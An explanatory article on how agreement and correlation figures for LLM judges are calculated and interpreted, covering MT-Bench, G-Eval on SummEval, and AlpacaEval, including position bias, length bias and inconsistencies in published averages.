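Many of the study's pairs compared models of unequal quality. GPT-4 gave LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, an average score of 2.61 out of 10, compared with 4.53 for Alpaca-13B, 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4 itself. Nine of the 15 possible pairs among the six systems include LLaMA-13B or Alpaca-13B.

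Suppose that half the items in a study come from closely matched pairs, where the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, and half come from unequal pairs, where it agrees 98% of the time. Overall agreement is then 84%. If the researchers replace the unequal pairs with more closely matched ones, agreement falls to 70%, or a kappa of about 0.40, even though the judge is the same.

Leaving out ties makes the remaining items easier still. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Inconsistent verdicts count as ties, so closely matched models produce more ties, which the 85% figure excludes.

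The 70% figure is more relevant to someone who uses a judge to decide whether a new version of a system is better than the last one. It also leaves out ties, so it is based on only some of the votes for those pairs.

### Is a judge that agrees as often as a human as good as a human?

Zheng and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4's 85% agreement with people was higher than the 81% between two people. That lead is too small to show that GPT-4 agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, though it is fair to say it does so about as often. If the votes are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 8 percentage points, and it would probably be wider if the calculation accounted for the same people and questions appearing many times. On the second turn with ties included, people agreed with one another slightly more often than GPT-4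 agreed with them (67% against 66%).

Zheng and colleagues also took the 85% to mean that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of people. When they checked this directly, GPT-4 matched the majority vote 85% of the time without ties and 67% with them, almost the same as its agreement with individual votes. But each item had only about 1.6 votes on average, so the "majority" was often one or two people. These data can't show whether GPT-4 is closer to a real consensus than a single person is.

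In first-turn cases, GPT-4 agrees with a randomly chosen labeller 66% of the time when ties are included and 85% when they are excluded. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree 81% and 90% of the time, respectively.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured people and GPT-4 against the majority vote on the 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human votes. They reported an accuracy of 83% for people and 67% for GPT-4. A person's own vote presumably counts towards the majority it is compared with, while GPT-4's doesn't, which would widen the gap. The gap was smaller with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, which was 0.48 between people and 0.40 between GPT-4 and people.

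The opposite mistake is to compare a judge's agreement with a pooled human label to people's agreement with one another, which makes the judge look better than people. A study by He and colleagues examined summaries of computer code whose content people had rated low and disagreed about. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the pooled human label was 0.41 to 0.45, while people's agreement with one another was close to zero. But when the study put a human rater in the judge's place, that person had a lead of similar size.

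Calderon and colleagues developed a fairer test, which removes one labeller at a time and checks, item by item, whether the LLM or the removed person agrees better with the remaining labellers. The LLM wins against that person if it does significantly better after an allowance for its lower cost, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the labellers. With a plain prompt, none of the six LLMs tested on MT-Bench won against any of the three experts. The best, GPT-4o, matched the majority in 68% of cases, about the same as GPT-4 in the original study.

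This doesn't prove that the LLMs were worse than the experts. The items had about two labels each, so "the remaining labellers" usually meant one person, and Calderon and colleagues warn that an LLM is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot. But MT-Bench is public and may have been in the LLMs' training data, which would tend to help them. The fairest conclusion is that similar agreement rates were not enough to show that an LLM could replace one of these experts.

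*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the test, which replaces one of three human labels on each item with the LLM's label and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. The study covers 20 datasets, but not MT-Bench. Across 201 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge passed in 35% with the default prompt and in 47% with the prompt that suited it best. All judges passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. A good result on MT-Bench would therefore be weak evidence that a judge can replace people on another task.

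Replacing all 58 labellers with an LLM judge is also different from replacing one, because the labellers' personal preferences may cancel out, while the judge's preferences affect every verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. They considered the data too limited to show whether the models really favoured their own answers, but agreement rates for individual items would hardly reveal such a bias.

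### The MT-Bench score is something else

The MT-Bench score, which people often confuse with the agreement figure, measures how good a system is. It is GPT-4's average mark, out of 10, for the system's 160 answers. GPT-3.5's score of 7.94 shows that GPT-4 rated its answers highly, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4's judgments match people's.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed the MT-Bench score as one of three measures of a system's quality, alongside its Chatbot Arena rating and MMLU result. The score and the agreement figure also come from different data. Stanford AIMS's database entry *MT-Bench* covers GPT-4's marks for 34 systems, while the human votes used to calculate agreement cover only six.

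The evidence for the score is also weaker than the 85% suggests. The score uses single-answer marks, which agreed with people in about 60% of cases when ties were included. That comparison tests only whether the better of two answers to the same question got the higher mark. It doesn't test whether an 8 for a poem is worth as much as an 8 for a proof, though the average counts them equally. Zheng and colleagues also warned that marks are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts with a different judge, so scores from different judges shouldn't be compared. Correlations with Chatbot Arena separately measure how well the scores rank systems.

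### The tests for position and length bias

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice and asked the LLM judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and chose whichever answer was shown first in 30%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24% and chose the answer shown first in the other three quarters. The test was deliberately hard, because the two answers were often about equally good. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but hardly changed its agreement with people.

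GPT-4's position bias also depended on the type of question. Its verdicts were consistent in 86% of cases for maths and coding but only 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities, the kinds of open-ended questions for which LLM judges are most needed. The maths verdicts could be consistent and still wrong. In a test with ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to three when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

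To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in two. GPT-4 could therefore usually spot plain repetition, but the test provides little evidence about the more common case in which the longer answer adds detail of doubtful value.

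Position bias now varies widely between judges. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order of MT-Bench answers changed 3.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 19% of the verdicts from Qwen 3 8B, a small model. They also reported a correlation of about 0.01 or less between the difference in answer length and the verdict for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge would show some correlation if better answers tended to be longer. The researchers caution that it does not prove length bias is gone.

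Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench as the most widely used benchmark for testing judges, but it does little to separate good judges from one another. This is probably due in part to disagreement among the human voters, whose verdicts have a kappa of only about 0.5 with one another. Even an excellent judge can't reach a kappa far above that when its verdicts are compared with single votes.

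## What does G-Eval's correlation of 0.514 measure?

G-Eval's 0.514 measures how closely GPT-4's ranking of summaries of the same news article matches people's ranking. For each of 100 articles, Liu and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between GPT-4's and people's rankings of 16 summaries, one criterion at a time. They averaged the correlations over the articles and then over four criteria. The calculation doesn't compare whole systems, and a judge that scored every summary one point too high would get the same correlation.

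### How G-Eval scores a text

The prompt starts with the task, rating a summary "on one metric", and a definition of that metric. A coherent summary, for example, should build from sentence to sentence and not be a heap of related information. Liu and colleagues then added the line "Evaluation Steps:" and had the model write the steps. For coherence it wrote three: identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. These steps go into the prompt for every summary, followed by the article, the summary and a form with one blank, "Coherence:". Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought, but the form is for scores only, so the judge writes no reasoning about the summary it is rating.

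The last step turns the judge's probabilities into a score:

score = Σ p(s) × s

where p(s) is the probability of the score s. Suppose the judge gives one summary a 10% chance of a 2, 60% of a 3 and 30% of a 4. The score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2. If a second summary has a 30% chance of a 2 and 10% of a 4, it gets 2.8. The most probable score is 3 for both, so whole-number scoring would probably produce a tie.

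Users could not see GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it score each summary 20 times and estimated each score's probability from how often it appeared. For the first summary above, the average of 20 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a second run could easily give 3.1 or 3.3. Some of the small differences between G-Eval's scores are therefore due to chance.

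Most of the 0.514 comes from GPT-4 rather than the procedure around it. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a score from 1 to 5 without the task description, criteria or evaluation steps, the average correlation was still 0.479. Leaving out only the evaluation steps lowered it to 0.500. GPT-3.5 with the full procedure reached only 0.401.

The steps may not help other judges. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested them with ChatGPT and found higher correlations for coherence, consistency and relevance but a lower one for fluency. Asking ChatGPT to analyse the summary before scoring it made a bigger difference, raising the pooled Pearson correlation for coherence from 0.45 with G-Eval's method to 0.64.

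### The human ratings in SummEval

The summaries come from a dataset that Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, built from 100 randomly chosen CNN and Daily Mail articles. Sixteen systems summarized each article, which makes 1,600 summaries. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- *coherence*: whether the sentences form a well-organized whole
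- *consistency*: whether the article supports every statement in the summary
- *fluency*: whether the individual sentences are well written
- *relevance*: whether the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest

The correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowd workers' was close to zero. One summary contained the words "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it about 3 on every dimension. Researchers who test evaluators on SummEval normally use the experts' ratings, and an evaluator that agrees fairly well with those may not agree with the crowd workers at all.

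The experts did not agree well at first either. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 after their first round, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which the experts could see each other's scores and re-examined those that differed by more than two points. Some of the increase came from correcting mistakes, but some may have come from experts moving towards their colleagues' scores.

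Gao, Ruan and colleagues calculated how well each expert's scores matched the average of all three experts' scores. The Spearman correlations, calculated per article and averaged over the four criteria, were 0.71, 0.79 and 0.83. G-Eval's 0.514 is well below all three, but the comparison favours the experts because each one's scores make up a third of the average.

SummEval's systems date from 2017 to 2019, and most rarely got facts wrong. Of the 17 systems for which Fabbri and colleagues list ratings, 12 averaged at least 4.8 out of 5 for consistency. On many articles, the correlation for consistency must therefore depend on a few bad summaries among many that the experts rated nearly perfect.

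### The printed average does not match its parts

The four correlations behind the 0.514 differ between the preprint by Liu and colleagues and the version published in December 2023, and neither set averages 0.514:

| Spearman correlation per article | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean of the four | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.514 |
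| Published version | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.536 | 0.514 |

Liu and colleagues seem to have revised the fluency result without updating the average. The error is small, but about as large as the effects they attribute to parts of the method.

Chiang and Lee noticed that the released fluency prompt asked for a score from 1 to 3, with criteria quite different from those people had used on their five-point scale. They also could not reproduce the preprint's figures from G-Eval's own code and GPT-4's saved responses. Most of the gap in Kendall's tau was in fluency, where they got 0.457 and the preprint has 0.378. The published version has 0.455, which removes most of this discrepancy.

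### Why weighting by probability helps one correlation and hurts the other

Liu and colleagues also tested G-Eval without the probabilities, and the two correlations pointed in opposite directions:

| Printed averages | Spearman | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| With probabilities | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| Without probabilities | 0.502 | 0.446 |

The reversal remains when the means are recalculated from the published version, so the averaging error did not cause it. Spearman is 0.54 with probabilities and 0.52 without, while tau is 0.44 with them and 0.46 without.

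Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which are common with whole-number scores and can raise tau even when the judge is no better. Suppose people's ratings put 100 pairs of summaries in a clear order. A judge that gives whole-number scores ties 40 of the pairs, gets 48 right and reverses 12, so its tau-b is (48 − 12) / √(60 × 100) = 0.46. Weighted scores then break the 40 ties, getting 23 right and 17 wrong. With 71 pairs now right and 29 wrong, the judge's tau-b falls to 0.42, even though it ordered more than half of the previously tied pairs correctly.

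This explanation works only for tau-b or another version of tau in which ties shrink the denominator. With tau-a, which divides by all the pairs, the same change would raise the result from 0.36 to 0.42.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the tau of the unweighted scores is not a fair comparison. That is reasonable if people rated the two summaries differently in most of the pairs that the judge scored equally. But weighting GPT-4's scores raises the Spearman correlation by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the case for weighting them is weak on either measure. The case is stronger for GPT-3.5, which did provide its probabilities. Weighting raised its Spearman correlation from 0.35 to 0.40 and left tau almost unchanged.

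### Other tasks give other figures

G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.588 on Topical-Chat, a set of 360 chatbot replies, and 0.611 on QAGS, a test of whether summaries are factually correct. Almost everything else changed along with the task, so these figures don't show that GPT-4 is better at judging conversation or facts than at judging summaries in general.

The Topical-Chat test uses 60 conversations with six replies each. Replies are judged on naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation). GPT-3.5 did as well as GPT-4 there, with a correlation of 0.585, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the dataset was relatively easy for G-Eval.

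The G-Eval paper describes its correlations for dialogue replies as "turn-level", but it is unclear whether they were calculated across all 360 replies or separately for the six replies to each conversation. The choice can matter a lot. When Chiang and Lee used G-Eval's method with ChatGPT, the Pearson correlation for groundedness was 0.31 across all replies and 0.69 when calculated per conversation.

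G-Eval's lead over older evaluators on this dataset is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues give UniEval, a smaller model trained to evaluate text, an average Spearman correlation of 0.417 and a figure of 0.453 for groundedness. UniEval's own paper, *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022), reports 0.575 for groundedness. In *Fusion-Eval*, Shu, Wichers and colleagues (2023) use UniEval's originally published scores, which average 0.577 across the same four criteria. If that average is right, G-Eval's lead is 0.01 rather than 0.17. A mix-up of coefficients could explain the difference. Chiang and Lee point out that the caption of the G-Eval table lists Spearman and Kendall correlations, while its column headings are for Pearson and Spearman.

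The 0.611 on QAGS is the mean of 0.685 for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.537 for summaries from XSum, another news dataset, whose summaries reuse less of the article's wording. SummEval also uses CNN and Daily Mail articles, but with the same judge and criterion, G-Eval's correlation for consistency is 0.507 on SummEval and 0.685 on QAGS. The people who labelled QAGS answered a yes-or-no question about each sentence, and the summaries came from different systems than those in SummEval. Those differences changed the correlation more than replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 did on SummEval.

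### The same scores, compared by article and by system

Averaging over systems can turn a weak evaluator into a seemingly strong one. Gao, Ruan and colleagues published Spearman correlations for SummEval at three levels. These are the results for consistency:

| Evaluator | Per article | Over system means | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.153 | 0.744 | 0.137 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
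| BERTScore | 0.105 | −0.077 | 0.118 |
| ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.833 | 0.425 |
| A single expert (range of three) | 0.712 to 0.843 | 0.965 to 0.990 | 0.797 to 0.902 |

ROUGE-1 hardly distinguishes better from worse summaries of the same article, but its correlation rises to 0.744 when scores are averaged for each system. That is higher than ChatGPT's per-article figure, so someone who didn't know the two numbers were calculated differently would choose the wrong evaluator. Averaging didn't improve the correlation for ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest shared sequence of words, or for BERTScore, which compares texts by similarity of meaning. Their errors on consistency evidently favour some systems over others and so don't cancel out.

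Shu and colleagues did the same for G-Eval, using the scores that Liu and colleagues had released:

| Kendall's tau for G-Eval with GPT-4 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per article (Liu and colleagues) | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.433 |
| Over system means (Shu and colleagues) | 0.733 | 0.583 | 0.778 | 0.883 |

With the four criteria combined into one score per system, tau was 0.912. The sixteen systems make 120 pairs, and a tau of 0.912 means G-Eval put only about five of those pairs in the wrong order. Both 0.418 and 0.912 are values of Kendall's tau for G-Eval on SummEval, and either could fairly describe the evaluator.

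The level can also change which evaluator correlates better with human ratings. On consistency ratings, ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, had a tau of 0.60 over system means, slightly above G-Eval's 0.583. Per article, its Spearman correlation was 0.187, while G-Eval's was 0.507. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that word counting works for ranking these systems because most of them copied heavily from the article, and copied text is usually accurate and also shares long runs of words with a reference. Ranking the systems was also hard for G-Eval because the experts' average scores for most of them differed by less than 0.2 points.

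Gao, Hu and colleagues ranked their evaluators on SummEval using 12 combinations of correlation coefficient and level, and no two rankings were the same. Changing the level affected the rankings more than changing the coefficient did.

### LLM judges and better writers

The evidence that an LLM judge agrees less well with people about better systems comes mainly from Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*. They used the 12 SummEval systems that write their own sentences instead of extracting them from the article. For each system, they correlated the judge's scores with the experts' scores over its 100 summaries. Then they correlated these 12 results with the systems' average human ratings. If a judge were equally good on weak and strong systems, the second correlation would be about zero. For GPT-4 it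 was −0.96 on relevance and −0.84 on fluency, so GPT-4's scores matched the experts' less closely for better systems.

A low correlation for a strong system doesn't necessarily mean the judge is poor. If people give nearly all of a system's summaries a 5, there are almost no differences in score for the judge to match. This probably explains much of the low correlation for fluency and consistency, but it is less convincing for relevance, where even the best systems averaged only about 4.3. The result is also based on only 12 systems.

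*Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (2024) found a similar drop outside summarization. G-Eval's usability scores had a Spearman correlation with domain experts' scores of 0.68 for answers from LongT5, an older model, but 0.35 for GPT-4's answers and 0.22 for ChatGPT's. The correlation for BLEU, a metric that counts shared words, also fell, from 0.46 for LongT5 to 0.15 for GPT-4. The better answers were apparently harder to tell apart using both metrics.

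Shen and colleagues also checked how often GPT-4 preferred the same system as people did. Averaged over the criteria, it agreed with them on 56 of the 66 pairs of systems. On the 11 pairs with the closest human ratings, it agreed on between six and seven, while guessing would give almost four. SummEval's high system-level correlations therefore depend partly on including systems that are easy to tell apart, as does MT-Bench's agreement rate.

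Liu and colleagues also used G-Eval with GPT-4 to score a dataset in which people had compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's summaries got higher average scores, even in the group where people had preferred the human-written ones. All the averages were between 3.75 and 4, so the gaps were less than a quarter of a point.

The G-Eval paper offers two explanations for why its scores leaned towards GPT-3.5's summaries. GPT-4 may apply the same idea of quality when it judges as a related model does when it writes. Or the summaries may have been too similar to judge, since the people who compared them had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.07. Nearly random human preferences would explain why G-Eval's scores didn't match them, but not why the scores leaned towards GPT-3.5 in every group. SummEval can't show which explanation is right, because its only GPT model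 is GPT-2, and a preference for the writing of recent LLMs would hardly affect the 0.514.

### Results since G-Eval

Recent small models do about as well on SummEval as GPT-4 did in 2023. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best small judge was Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, with Spearman correlations of 0.619 for coherence, 0.555 for consistency, 0.423 for fluency and 0.482 for relevance. Their mean is 0.52, close to G-Eval's 0.514, though the two are comparable only if both are averages per article. A weaker judge, Phi-4-mini, had a Spearman correlation of 0.405 for coherence but a Cohen's kappa of only 0.019.

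Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used G-Eval's weighted scores with two newer open models and rounded the results to whole numbers. They measured agreement with the experts' median rating using Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike a correlation, penalizes a judge for scoring too high or too low:

| Krippendorff's alpha | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
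|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.50 | 0.64 | −0.42 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.53 | −0.11 | 0.52 |

The models may be able to recognize a fluent sentence despite their negative values for fluency. Haldar and colleagues point out that their prompt, like SummEval's own definition, asked for text without formatting problems, while all the summaries in the dataset are in lower case. The experts evidently ignored the missing capitals and gave most systems averages above 4.7. If a judge deducts points for them, its alpha can be negative even when its ordering is good.

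Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from the models' internal activations. For fluency, these reached an alpha of 0.56 with Gemma and 0.60 with Qwen. The activations therefore contained useful information about fluency that the models' scores did not convey. But the classifiers were trained on other expert ratings, so they could also learn that the experts rarely gave less than a 5, information the judges did not have.

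Researchers have reported better results than G-Eval's with other methods on the same dataset. Fusion-Eval, which shows the judge the scores of several older evaluators, had a tau of 0.962 over system means. It reversed about two of the 120 pairs of systems, while G-Eval reversed five. In *CHECK-EVAL*, Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024) had GPT-4 write a checklist for each criterion and count how many points a summary met. They also reported higher correlations than G-Eval's.

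Two studies that name the same dataset may not have used the same summaries. Liu and colleagues used all 16 systems, and Shen and colleagues used 12. Haldar and colleagues report agreement on a test set of 320 summaries, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses 700 summaries from seven systems. A per-article correlation over seven systems is a different test from one over 16, and it will be easier or harder depending on which nine systems were left out.

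## How well does AlpacaEval's judge agree with people, and how much of that is answer length?

On about 650 pairs of answers, the GPT-4 evaluator from the first version of AlpacaEval agreed with the majority of crowd workers 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single crowd worker did (65.7%). But always picking the longer answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time, so the 69.2% is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 recognises a good answer.

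### What goes into a win rate

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from five existing test sets that Dubois, Li and colleagues combined in *AlpacaFarm* (2023) for research on training small chatbots. Most of the instructions are simple requests, such as questions about the causes of the Great Depression or toys for imaginative play.

Version 1 of AlpacaEval used GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003 as the baseline, and counted each verdict as a win or a loss. Version 2, released in January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. It also replaces the win or loss with the probability the judge gives to the system's answer. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on three instructions, the system scores their average, 63%, whereas counting wins would give it two out of three, or 67%.

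These changes put the two versions on different scales. The version 1 figures below come from AlpacaEval's documentation, and the version 2 figures from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*:

| System | Version 1, GPT-4 as judge | Version 1, Claude as judge | Version 1, ChatGPT as judge | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 77.0% | 73.8% | 15.8% to 23.6% |
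| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | 32.3% | 45.2% | 2.6% |

Someone who mixed the versions would conclude that Alpaca-7B, with 26.5%, is better than GPT-4, with 23.6%. The range for GPT-4 in version 2 covers three leaderboard entries. The lowest score belongs to the June 2023 model, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters. Answers from the other two entries averaged about 1,370 characters, and the baseline's averaged 2,049.

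The harder baseline probably explains only part of the difference. If only the baseline had changed, the Bradley-Terry model would give the same gap in strength between GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B in both versions. The gap is 4.0 in version 1 and 2.4 in version 2, even using GPT-4's best result. The judge matters too, as the first three columns show. ChatGPT's verdicts were less consistent than GPT-4's, and random errors pull every win rate towards 50%.

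### How the human comparison works

The human labels also come from AlpacaFarm. Dubois, Li and colleagues gave 34 crowd workers a test of 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time. The guidelines mentioned helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, but left the final decision to each worker's own preference. Workers could not choose a tie, but they could mark an answer as only slightly better.

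The researchers also dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This was reasonable because random clicking would produce the same rate, but it means agreement with GPT-4 helped determine whose labels counted.

For the validation, four workers labelled each of roughly 650 pairs. AlpacaEval sets one label aside and checks whether it matches the majority of the other three. It repeats this for each label and averages the results. If three people chose A and one chose B, the human score for that pair is 75%. AlpacaEval compares the judge's choice with the same majorities, so the judge gets 100% for choosing A and 0% for choosing B.

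| Evaluator | Agreement with the majority | Chose the longer answer | Spearman correlation over systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval version 1 | 69.2% | 68% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 79% | 0.90 |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | 64% | 1.00 (by definition) |
| GPT-4 with LMSYS's prompt | 65.3% | 74% | 0.98 |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 100% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 59% | 0.72 |

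(The third column covers only pairs whose lengths differ by more than 30 characters.)

With 650 items, each agreement rate has a sampling error of three or four percentage points either way, so GPT-4's 3.5-point lead over a single person is weak evidence that it does better.

An agreement of 69.2% isn't necessarily close to the maximum either. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, an agreement of 65.7% would mean a split of about 74 to 26, and a judge that always chose the more popular answer would score 83%. Some pairs divide people more evenly than others, which lowers the maximum, but these figures don't show by how much.

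The 69.2% figure also applies only to version 1's judge. A similar evaluator with GPT-4 Turbo reached 68.1%, but it gave plain verdicts instead of the probabilities that version 2 uses.

### What the longest-answer rule shows

A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the human majority on 62.2% of items. Guessing would give 50%, so the rule is 12 points above chance, compared with 16 for a person and 19 for GPT-4.

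On a rough estimate, a shared preference for length accounts for about five of GPT-4's 19 points, not 12, because GPT-4 doesn't always choose the longer answer. If GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time and people 64%, and their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on 0.68 × 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.36 = 55% of items, five points above 50%. The true share is larger if both favour length on the same items, for example when one answer is much longer than the other.

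ChatGPT agreed with people on fewer items than a rule that always picks the longer answer, but its ranking of systems was much closer to people's ranking (a correlation of 0.72, against 0.27 for the rule). ChatGPT's mistakes were apparently spread over many systems, while the rule's mistakes consistently favour systems that write long answers.

A few such mistakes can spoil a ranking. Suppose nine systems contribute equally many items, and an evaluator ranks the systems perfectly except that it gets every item from the worst one wrong and puts that system first. This lowers item-level agreement by at most 11 percentage points, but the Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0.4.

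In an extreme example from AlpacaFarm, LLaMA-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, wrote answers averaging 950 characters. They were almost twice as long as those from GPT-4, which the researchers had asked to be brief. People preferred GPT-4's answers to the baseline's 69.8% of the time, but LLaMA-7B's only 6.5% of the time. LLaMA-7B was probably not among the nine systems behind the 0.27, though, because such an outlier would have lowered the rule's Pearson correlation below 0.56.

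With only nine systems, the rule's correlation has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.8, using a standard approximation. The GPT-4 evaluator's interval is 0.86 to 0.99, so the difference between the two correlations is unlikely to be due to chance. AlpacaEval's developers also compared win rates based on GPT-4's judgments with those based on people's judgments for 22 systems, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.94.

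The rule also shows that a judge can raise its agreement with people by favoring longer answers, which is a problem when choosing an evaluator by that measure. When a judge can't tell which of two answers is better, guessing matches these crowd workers half the time, while choosing the longer answer matches them 62% of the time. One variant of the GPT-4 evaluator in AlpacaEval's documentation agreed with people on 71.0% of items, more than the recommended version, but chose the longer answer 75% of the time. The developers advise against evaluators that choose the longer answer more than about 70% of the time.

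### Is the preference for length a mistake?

GPT-4 chose the longer answer only slightly more often than people did. AlpacaEval's developers suspect that the human preference for longer answers comes from the way they collected the labels and isn't "a true human bias", so GPT-4's similar preference may not reflect what people like. They also noticed that their crowd workers often valued style over factual accuracy. According to AlpacaEval's leaderboard page, it is unclear whether wordier answers are more useful in practice.

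AlpacaFarm paid its human annotators $0.25 per pair, assuming a comparison would usually take less than a minute, and the median time was about 37 seconds. In that time, it is easier to notice an answer's length than to check its facts.

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also collected four labels per item and calculated agreement in the same way, but obtained very different results from crowd workers who took about 180 seconds per comparison. Always picking the longer answer matched people on only 43.1% of items, while always picking the shorter one matched them on 53.2%. A single person reached 67.0%.

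More time may have made these workers less impressed by length, but other things also changed. Lyu and colleagues chose the answers so that half were longer than the baseline's and half were shorter, which removes any advantage long answers get from being written by better systems. They also allowed ties and used different tasks. The longer-answer rule matched people on 28% of items when the answer was in a supplied text, but on 55% when the task was to combine several documents, so people seem to like longer answers when there is more to say.

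The extra time raised agreement between people only slightly, to 67.0%, compared with AlpacaEval's 65.7%. Many of the pairs may have no clearly better answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) used pairs in which one answer objectively follows the instruction better, and two expert readers agreed on 94% of a sample of 80. On pairs without such a difference, length may work as a tie-breaker.

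If hurried crowd work were the whole explanation, experts should not prefer longer answers. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this with answers that GPT-4 had written to order, some correct and some with deliberate errors, at about 100 or 50 words. Crowd workers, 20 experts with master's degrees, GPT-4 and Claude compared them in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings:

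| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Crowd workers rated a long answer with major errors above a short correct one, but experts did not. Experts still preferred the long correct answer to the short correct one by 133 points, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. The gap was 121 points (67%) for crowd workers and 386 points (90%) for GPT-4.

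Wu and Aji concluded from the share of choices that experts had the weakest preference for length. The ratings are less clear, because the gap between the long and short versions was larger for experts than for crowd workers in five of the six kinds of answer studied. The experts judged only 200 pairs, so their ratings are imprecise. Still, the results suggest that hurried workers miss errors, not that hurry creates the preference for length.

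### When people want the extra length

A longer answer often contains more information, so a preference for it may be sensible. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separated length from information by having GPT-4 Turbo judge answers that were longer but no more informative. An answer repeated three times lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details did much worse than normal ones.

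They also asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise and for detailed answers, and had both people and GPT-4 Turbo compare these with its normal answers. The concise answers won 10.8% of the time when people judged and 16.0% when GPT-4 Turbo did. The detailed answers won 61.6% and 65.8%. The difference between concise and detailed was therefore about 50 points for both, which is the best evidence here that people prefer fuller answers. But a concise answer usually leaves something out, so the experiment doesn't show that people like length for its own sake.

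Some judges seem to prefer longer answers for their length alone. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five newer judges on pairs of answers in which one was a copy of the other with mostly filler added. Three judges preferred the padded version, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the original, at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, these four judges chose it in 88% to 100% of cases, so the three biased judges could recognise useful content but also rewarded filler.

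In spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people. As in AlpacaEval, both preferred longer answers, the judges more strongly.

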